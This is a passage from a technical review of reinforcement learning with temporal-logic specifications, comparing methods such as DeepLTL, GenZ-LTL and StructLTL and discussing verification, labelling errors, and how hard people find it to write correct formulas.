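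On the cart, the gradient methods reached returns above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, within 20 million steps. SAC earned no meaningful reward in any of its five runs, and PPO failed in one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO needed all 100 million steps to converge, while the gradient methods needed 20 million. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose state consists of 37 numbers, only the gradient methods came close to the best possible return.

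The formulas seem to have caused the difficulty. When Bozkurt and colleagues replaced them with simple ones, such as "eventually move at 0.5 metres per second", all four algorithms scored above 0.9 on every robot. PPO and SAC did equally well with smooth and abrupt rewards, so smoothing the reward alone did not help them. The advantage came from the gradients, so the method needs a simulator that can supply accurate ones.

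The returns are only a proxy for the satisfaction probability. When a quantity exceeds its threshold by 0.1, the formula above assigns a probability of only 52 per cent to its being over the threshold. The curve has to be steep relative to the margins that matter, and Bozkurt and colleagues list its shape as another setting to tune.

### Predicting success without an automaton

Translating a formula into an automaton can take doubly exponential time. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, avoid the translation by training two networks, a predictor and an actor. The predictor estimates from the run so far whether the agent will satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton state. A program still has to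 check each finished run against the specification, because the predictor learns from the results.

In the main experiment, a four-legged robot had to repeatedly visit a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and never enter a red one or collide with a second robot. The learned policy chose only the direction of travel, and a fixed controller moved the legs. Training for each of five seeds used 1,000 rounds of 512 episodes, or about 346 million decisions.

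Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, although both had access to the automaton. It also learned the most slowly. Its lead over CyclER is smaller than the spread of CyclER's results (0.022). The reward increases each time the robot completes the task, so it does not measure how often the robot entered the red landmark or hit the other robot.

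In a second experiment, the agent had to do one errand any number of times and then another errand exactly as often, a task that no finite automaton can express. On a ten-by-ten grid, four of five Actor-Predictor runs learned to do each errand nine times, and the fifth learned to do each once. CyclER, with a 137-state automaton that could count to 15, learned to do each twice. Its automaton covered every count that any agent reached, so CyclER was limited by learning rather than by what the automaton could express. The predictor may not explain all of Actor-Predictor's advantage, because Brozovich and colleagues also gave much more weight to runs with high rewards. With weaker weighting, their agent did each errand only once, as did an ordinary algorithm without a predictor.

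The predictor's features can provably replace the automaton state if different automaton states always lead to clearly different chances of success. This condition can fail in simple tasks. Suppose a robot has to visit a and b in either order and is halfway between them. Its chance of success may be the same whether it has already visited a or b, but it needs to go to b in the first case and to a in the second. The proof also assumes that a run succeeds as soon as it reaches an accepting state, so it doesn't cover endless patrols.

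The automaton may not be much of an obstacle for formulas of moderate length. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) built one for a chain of 12 subgoals in about 0.4 seconds.

### One policy for many formulas

With most of these methods, a new formula means training a new policy. A multi-task policy instead receives the formula as an input, and its developers hope that it will obey formulas it never met in training. Three recent methods share most of their steps:

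1. Translate the new formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Search the automaton for paths that lead to a loop through an accepting state.
3. Turn each path into a list of subgoals, each of which states what the agent must make true and what it must avoid in the meantime.
4. Use learned value estimates to choose the most promising option, and follow it until the automaton state changes.

For the patrol formula, the list is "reach a, avoid c", then "reach b, avoid c", repeated forever. The methods differ in how much of the list they give the policy.

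DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate introduced in 2025, gives the policy the whole list of subgoals. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), Guo, Işık and colleagues give it only the current subgoal, arguing that a policy trained on short lists will perform poorly on longer ones, whereas a single subgoal always resembles those seen in training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also trains a second value function that estimates the worst future violation, and uses that estimate to penalise dangerous actions.

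GenZ-LTL also simplifies the agent's observations. In ZoneEnv, a standard test environment, a simulated robot drives among coloured zones and measures its distance to each colour. GenZ-LTL reduces these measurements to two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zones to avoid, so "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" become the same problem. This reduction works only if every proposition has the same kind of measurement.

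StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, again uses the whole list of subgoals but describes each one more compactly. Suppose a subgoal requires a without c, and b and d don't matter. DeepLTL would list four acceptable combinations of labels: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both. StructLTL uses the formula a ∧ ¬c, so a policy that has learned about a and c separately can reuse that knowledge. An attention mechanism lets later subgoals influence how the agent pursues the current one.

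### One subgoal at a time, or the whole path?

Jackermeier and colleagues designed a test for the weakness they suspected in GenZ-LTL. In their version of ZoneEnv, all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that has to visit both colours must therefore go to green first, although the formula doesn't specify that order.

The table gives average success rates for formulas that an agent can satisfy in finitely many steps. The first two rows come from Guo and colleagues, who tested five seeds with 100 runs each. The other rows come from Jackermeier and colleagues, who tested ten seeds with 512 runs each.

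| Environment and formulas | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv, four shorter formulas | 91% | 99% | – |
| ZoneEnv, four longer formulas | 87% | 98% | – |
| Disappearing zones, five formulas without the trap | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Disappearing zones, three formulas with the trap | 85% | 55% | 93% |
| Warehouse, ten formulas | 77% | 75% | 93% |

GenZ-LTL beats DeepLTL in the ordinary environment but loses to it when one subgoal can make another impossible. For the formula "visit purple or red, and then green", GenZ-LTL succeeded 49 per cent of the time and StructLTL 95 per cent. One would expect a rate near one half if the robot chose whichever of the two first zones was easier to reach. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing subgoals greedily can miss a solution. A designer who understood the environment well enough to anticipate the problem could add "not purple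 until green" to the formula, and GenZ-LTL would then treat purple as something to avoid.

In the warehouse, a robot carries crates and vases between regions, and several propositions can be true at once. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations don't work there, so Jackermeier and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL without them. One task was to pick up a crate and put it down only in region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 67 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 6 per cent. In another test, agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions had to carry a crate and a vase into region A together and put both down there. StructLTL succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, GenZ-LTL in 59 per cent and DeepLTL in 4 per cent.

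GenZ-LTL has advantages where its assumptions hold. In the environment with disappearing zones, it completed one typical task in an average of 179 steps, compared with 222 for StructLTL. When the robot had to visit red, green and yellow repeatedly, GenZ-LTL completed 4.4 rounds in 1,000 steps, compared with 3.1 for StructLTL. GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal after a time limit. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, the robot could enter a zone that was both blue and green, or a magenta one. No blue and green zones overlapped, and the competing methods got stuck, while GenZ-LTL eventually switched to magenta. StructLTL assumes that the designer already knows which combinations of labels are possible.

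The argument about long lists applies more to DeepLTL than to planning ahead in general. Guo and colleagues found that DeepLTL's success rate fell as the number of subgoals rose towards 12, while GenZ-LTL's stayed high. Jackermeier and colleagues report that StructLTL, trained on lists of at most two subgoals, still had high success rates on chains of up to 12. The evidence favours StructLTL where subgoals interact or propositions overlap, and GenZ-LTL where subgoals are independent, speed matters and the sensors suit the method. Each group ran the other's method itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

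### What a success rate supports

For one formula in LetterWorld, a small grid of letters, Guo and colleagues report that GenZ-LTL had a success rate of 1.00. If a network completes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate p could still be about 3 per cent, because

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

If a network completed all 512 of Jackermeier and colleagues' runs, the engineer could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 0.6 per cent. This limit applies only to the formula, environment and episode length used in those runs.

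Averages over several seeds can also hide differences between networks. StructLTL's ten networks delivered a crate to one place and a vase to another in 88 per cent of 5,120 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 70 to 98 per cent. If every network had the same success rate, the interval would extend less than one percentage point either way. The networks must therefore have differed considerably, and someone who trains a single network could get one of the worse ones.

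To support a claim about unseen formulas, researchers need to test a sample of formulas as well as a sample of runs. StructLTL succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on each of its 18 finite tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of the formulas users might write, its success rate could be below 80 per cent on up to 15 per cent of such formulas. The researchers chose the tasks by hand, so that 15 per cent figure is itself uncertain.

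Endless tasks are harder to test. Guo and colleagues used a formula with the same form as the patrol formula: visit blue and green repeatedly, and never enter yellow or magenta. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, ten times the length of a training episode. GenZ-LTL averaged 55 rounds and broke the safety rule in 7 per cent of runs, while DeepLTL averaged 30 rounds and broke it in 39 per cent. The average numbers of rounds exclude runs with a violation.

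No number of rounds can confirm the requirement "again and again", so the violations are more informative. The robot passed 93 per cent of its tests, but if 7 per cent of the remaining runs failed in every further 10,000 steps, about 52 per cent would have failed by step 100,000, and the probability of satisfying the formula for ever would be zero.

### From simulation to a physical robot

Researchers use simulators partly to save training time. StructLTL needed 20 million steps in the environment with disappearing zones and 200 million in the warehouse. On a single graphics card, Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten networks at once in about 30 minutes for the first task and three hours for the second. A physical robot that made five decisions a second, as the simulated four-legged robot did, would need 46 days for the first task and 15 months for the second.

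A policy trained in simulation also has to work with real sensors. Jackermeier and colleagues list their reliance on a perfect labelling function as a limitation, and suggest learning the labels from sensor data or using pre-trained models to detect events. If a camera gives a wrong label once in 1,000 decisions, about half of all 675-decision episodes will contain at least one error. A single false sighting of *a* could make the automaton record a visit that never happened and send the robot on to *b*.

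### Verifying the trained network

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which tries to prove that every run meets the specification, from falsification, which searches for a run that violates it. Falsification can find faults that random trials miss, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the specification holds. Researchers have used model checkers to check learned policies in small environments with known probabilities, as Shao and Kwiatkowska did with PRISM.

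Larger networks are much harder to verify because methods such as Kong and colleagues' slow down sharply with each added dimension. GenZ-LTL's policy takes 37 numbers as input even after its observations are simplified, and Ant's state also consists of 37 numbers.

Splitting a task into subtasks makes verification faster as well as learning. A verifier usually has to overestimate the set of states a robot might reach, and these overestimates grow as it follows the robot for longer. With compositional policies, it can check each network over one short stretch. For the patrol robot, two proofs might be enough:

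- From every state in a region around a, the first network reaches a region around b without entering c.
- From every state in that region around b, the second network returns to the region around a without entering c.

Together, these proofs cover the whole infinite patrol. The regions have to match exactly, because a robot that arrives at b too fast may be in a state that the second proof doesn't cover. The proofs must also show that the robot completes each leg with certainty or with probability 1, because a fixed risk on every leg would eventually cause a failure, as on the wet shortcut.

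A policy that pursues one subgoal at a time suits this kind of proof, because a proof about "reach blue, avoid green" could be reused for every formula that contains that subgoal. StructLTL's actions also depend on later subgoals, so a verifier might have to check the same subgoal again for each list of subgoals. Matching the regions would reveal the trap with the disappearing zones before anyone used the robot. No policy can reach green from the state where the robot has just entered purple, so the proof for the next subgoal would fail.

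## Does the formula say what was meant?

Every guarantee so far starts from a formula that somebody had to write. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls this step arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems, because formal methods are subject to "garbage in, garbage out". In a project on automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. In a follow-up study, preparation took over 1,000 hours, and the 1,620 checks took about five minutes each, or 135 hours in total. The preparation covered system models as well as requirements, so these figures don't isolate the time spent writing formulas. RL can replace the system model with experience, but someone still has to supply the formula.

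Advocates of formulas argue that formulas are clearer than rewards. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, say LTL is popular partly because it resembles natural language, though they also call writing specifications by hand error-prone. A formula does remove one kind of mistake. A designer who writes G ¬c doesn't have to work out whether a penalty of 100 outweighs the points for a faster route, but can still specify the wrong behavior.

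### Two ways to cheat a delivery rule

Suppose an office robot has to bring parcels to people who press a button at a desk. The rule "every request is eventually delivered" becomes

G (request → F delivery)

If the robot parks against the desk so that nobody can reach the button, no request ever occurs, and the formula is true. A good optimiser may select this behaviour. If each trip carries a small risk of permanent breakdown, a robot that keeps serving requests eventually fails with a request outstanding, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while that of the robot blocking the desk is 1.

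The designer could add G F request, which requires requests to keep coming. Blocking the desk then violates the formula, but if people stop ordering parcels for their own reasons, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The designer could instead make G F request a condition, so that the robot has to deliver only if requests keep coming. But the robot could then satisfy the formula by blocking the desk, because that makes the condition false. The designer could also forbid blocking, but this needs a new proposition and a way to detect blocking, and it doesn't cover tricks the designer hasn't thought of, such as unplugging the button.

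The formula also allows any delay, so a robot that delivers each parcel after a year satisfies it. A deadline of 20 steps fixes this. LTL has no symbol for "within 20 steps", so the designer has to write "delivery now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on, with 20 nested next operators. The automaton grows from two states to 22 because it must count the steps since the oldest open request. On a floor with 100 cells, the product grows from 200 states to 2,200.

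The deadline also changes what is achievable. If the desk is 15 moves away and the wheels spin on one move in ten, the robot misses a 20-step deadline about 1.1 per cent of the time. It has only a 32 per cent chance of meeting every deadline in a shift of 100 such deliveries, and over an infinite run it is certain to miss one. The designer must therefore decide how many late parcels are acceptable, which the original sentence did not specify.

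Some deadlines are events instead of numbers. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a philosopher who, whenever she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the run ends when the ice cream melts, LTLf expresses this as G (wants → F eats). Ordinary LTL needs an extra proposition, "melted", and three more requirements: the ice cream starts unmelted, eventually melts, and stays melted.

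### What automatic checks can find

Rozier describes several checks that a designer can run on the formulas themselves. A satisfiability check tests whether at least one run satisfies a formula. She recommends applying it to each formula, to its negation, and to all the requirements together. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is true of every run and so requires nothing. A realisability check tests whether a program could meet the requirements whatever its inputs, and takes much more computation. Coverage checks look for behaviour that the requirements leave out, although researchers define coverage in several ways.

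A vacuity check finds parts of a formula that don't affect whether it holds in a given model. In Rozier's standard example, which has the same form as the delivery rule, the request can never occur. Running this check before training would not detect the problem with the robot at the desk, because requests can occur in the office model until the robot learns to prevent them, so the designer has to check the model together with the trained policy. None of these checks would detect the year-long delay. The delivery rule is satisfiable and realisable, and requests do occur, so only a person who knows what the office needs can see that something is missing from the rule.

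### How well people read and write temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a roboticist's introduction to LTL that contained a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The researchers first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing ones in three further surveys. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether runs satisfied a formula. The later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues used similar tasks and added LTLf. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the first three rows.

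| Group | People | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers with some exposure to LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Applied logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Novices, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Novices, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| Students on a course using LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
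| Students on a course using LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of an LTLf symposium and others | 24 | 20% | 34% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when reading them. The symposium group did worse than the students on the LTLf courses, perhaps because the students had just had lectures and did the questions as homework, while the symposium group was at first given 15 minutes. The error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary formulas, since the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. Some answers also fitted another reasonable reading of the English sentence.

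The most common writing error in the 2022 study was leaving out "always". For the patrol robot, this would mean writing ¬c instead of G ¬c. The formula ¬c only requires the robot to be outside c at the first step, so the robot could satisfy it and still drive into c one step later.

People also misread "until". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example "no cookie until the homework is done". In LTL, a child who never does the homework breaks this rule even without eating a cookie, because p U q requires q (the homework being done) to happen. Many participants overlooked this. Others believed that p (no cookie) has to stop when q starts, which would force the child to eat a cookie the moment the homework is done.

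Specialists can also make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues report that students often wrote G red U ¬red. The researchers call this formula unsatisfiable, but any run in which the red light is off at the first step satisfies it, because an "until" formula is true immediately if its right-hand side already holds. A satisfiability check would therefore not catch the students' mistake.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people judge whether a specification is good enough, a task closer to an engineer's job. They showed 62 people positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win for the blue team, some plan that met it would let blue lose, or no plan could meet it.

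On average, participants answered 45 per cent of 30 questions correctly. Half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the specification as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

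Participants had to reason about every possible plan as well as read a formula, and most had only brief training, so a practised engineer might do much better. Still, the result counts against the claim that formulas are easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had asked people other than the authors to interpret the specifications. None of these studies had people write rewards for the same tasks, so they can't show whether formulas or rewards lead to more mistakes.

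### When the labels are wrong

A correct formula still depends on the labelling function. A proof of G ¬c covers only the places the robot's camera labels c.

Even rare labelling errors can change which policy is best over an infinite run. Suppose the camera has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a at each step, and the same chance of falsely reporting b, independently of other steps. A robot that never leaves its charging bay will then, with probability 1, be labelled as visiting both places infinitely often. It satisfies G F a ∧ G F b according to the labels, and would receive the full random-ending reward from Hahn and colleagues. If the camera can also falsely report c in this way, even a robot that stays well away from c will, with probability 1, violate G ¬c according to the labels. Every policy then has zero probability of satisfying G ¬c, so the learner has no basis for preferring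 one that avoids c.

The designer can require three sightings in a row before the automaton reacts. If errors are independent, three false sightings of c in a row would occur about once in a billion steps, or once in six years for a robot that makes five decisions a second. The robot then reacts to a real sighting two steps late, so it needs a wider margin around c. The calculation fails if errors come in bursts, for example because a reflection looks like c for several seconds.

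Training can make missed sightings more common. If sunlight hides c from the camera on one approach, a learner that tries every approach will find that this one never costs it any reward. A camera test on randomly chosen images may include very few from that direction. The designer therefore needs to measure the error rate on the routes that the trained robot actually takes. The two risks then add up:

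P(robot enters c) ≤ P(labels report c) + P(robot enters c unreported)

If a proof limits the first term to 1 per cent per shift and tests limit the second to 2 per cent, the risk of entering c is at most 3 per cent per shift. Testing provides the weaker part of this guarantee, however rigorous the proof is.

Some learning methods, such as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai's reward machines, allow for small measurement errors. This helps if the robot's position estimate is off by a few centimetres, but not if the camera system misclassifies c as bare floor.

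### Refining a specification automatically

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, deal with specifications that are too coarse to learn from. Their program, AutoSpec, works with SPECTRL, the language of reach-and-avoid tasks that DiRL uses. When a learner keeps failing at one subtask, AutoSpec examines its recorded runs and tries four changes in turn:

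1. Shrink the target region to the part that the robot has reached, and add places where it has failed to the forbidden area.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
3. Keep only the starting states from which the robot tends to succeed.
4. Add a detour through another region that the specification already names.

In one test, the target region included a room that the robot could enter but not leave. AutoSpec removed this room from the target, and the success rate rose from 15 to 85 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, DiRL succeeded about 20 per cent of the time without AutoSpec and about 60 per cent with it. Another learner, LSTS, divides its training among all the subtasks at once. With LSTS, some subtasks produced no successful runs, which AutoSpec needs.

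Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make the task easier by weakening the specification. But it also can't correct a specification that forbids something the user wanted, because a refinement can only exclude more runs. If the original allows something the user didn't want, AutoSpec will exclude that behavior only if it happens to get in the way of learning. For example, if a robot succeeds by blocking the request desk, AutoSpec will leave the specification unchanged.

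### Asking the user to judge behaviour

Repairing the meaning requires information from the person who knows what the robot should do. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) obtains it without asking anyone to read or write a formula. The program lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the user's answers so far. It compares its current best guess with another candidate, finds a short run that satisfies only one of the two, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the formulas. If no run distinguishes them, they are equivalent, and the program drops the other candidate without asking the user.

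One example concerns a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user wants every pickup to be followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The formula G (pickup → F deliver) looks right, but it accepts two pickups followed by a single delivery. When the program shows this run, the user can reject it without knowing any logic. The program found the intended formula,

G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver))

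after 16 questions. It needed 20 without a hint from the user that a delivery should follow a pickup.

In tests on 36 formulas, the program always found the right one if it compared its guess with every remaining alternative. It asked 16.2 questions on average when it could show any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could show only runs that were possible in a particular environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order of the comparisons, but when the program used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

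A simulated teacher that never made a mistake gave all the answers. A person who judged each run correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right only 44 per cent of the time, and one wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula. The program also needs a large enough limit on the size of the formula and the right propositions, because no formula on the list can forbid "blocking the desk" if nobody has defined it.

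Random tests reveal little about a formula. In the environments, a version that compared the guess with only three rivals at a time, and sometimes stopped too early, returned a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. Roy and Huang tested each result on up to 60 random runs, which exposed only three of the 135 errors. Even 300 tests exposed only 21. The wrong formulas that the tests missed disagreed with the intended one on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. But an RL agent doesn't act at random. If the runs that the wrong formula accepts by mistake are easier to achieve, training will lead the agent to them.

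### Translation by language models

A language model can turn an engineer's sentence into a formula within seconds. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that engineers already use language models this way, but that the models make errors and so need accurate human supervision. The supervisor must judge whether a plausible formula is right, a task much like the one Siu and colleagues' participants found so hard.

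Accuracy on single sentences can also mislead. If a model translated 95 per cent of requirements correctly and its errors were independent, it would translate a 20-requirement specification without error only 36 per cent of the time. Some errors come from the sentence itself. "Every request is eventually delivered" translates correctly into a formula with no deadline, so a robot could wait a year before delivering and still satisfy it.

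Questions about behaviour could make the supervisor's job easier. According to Roy and Huang, Gavran and colleagues built a system in 2020 that generates candidate formulas from a description in ordinary language and one example run, then asks the user to judge runs on which the candidates differ. The user can choose only among these candidates, which may not include the intended formula.
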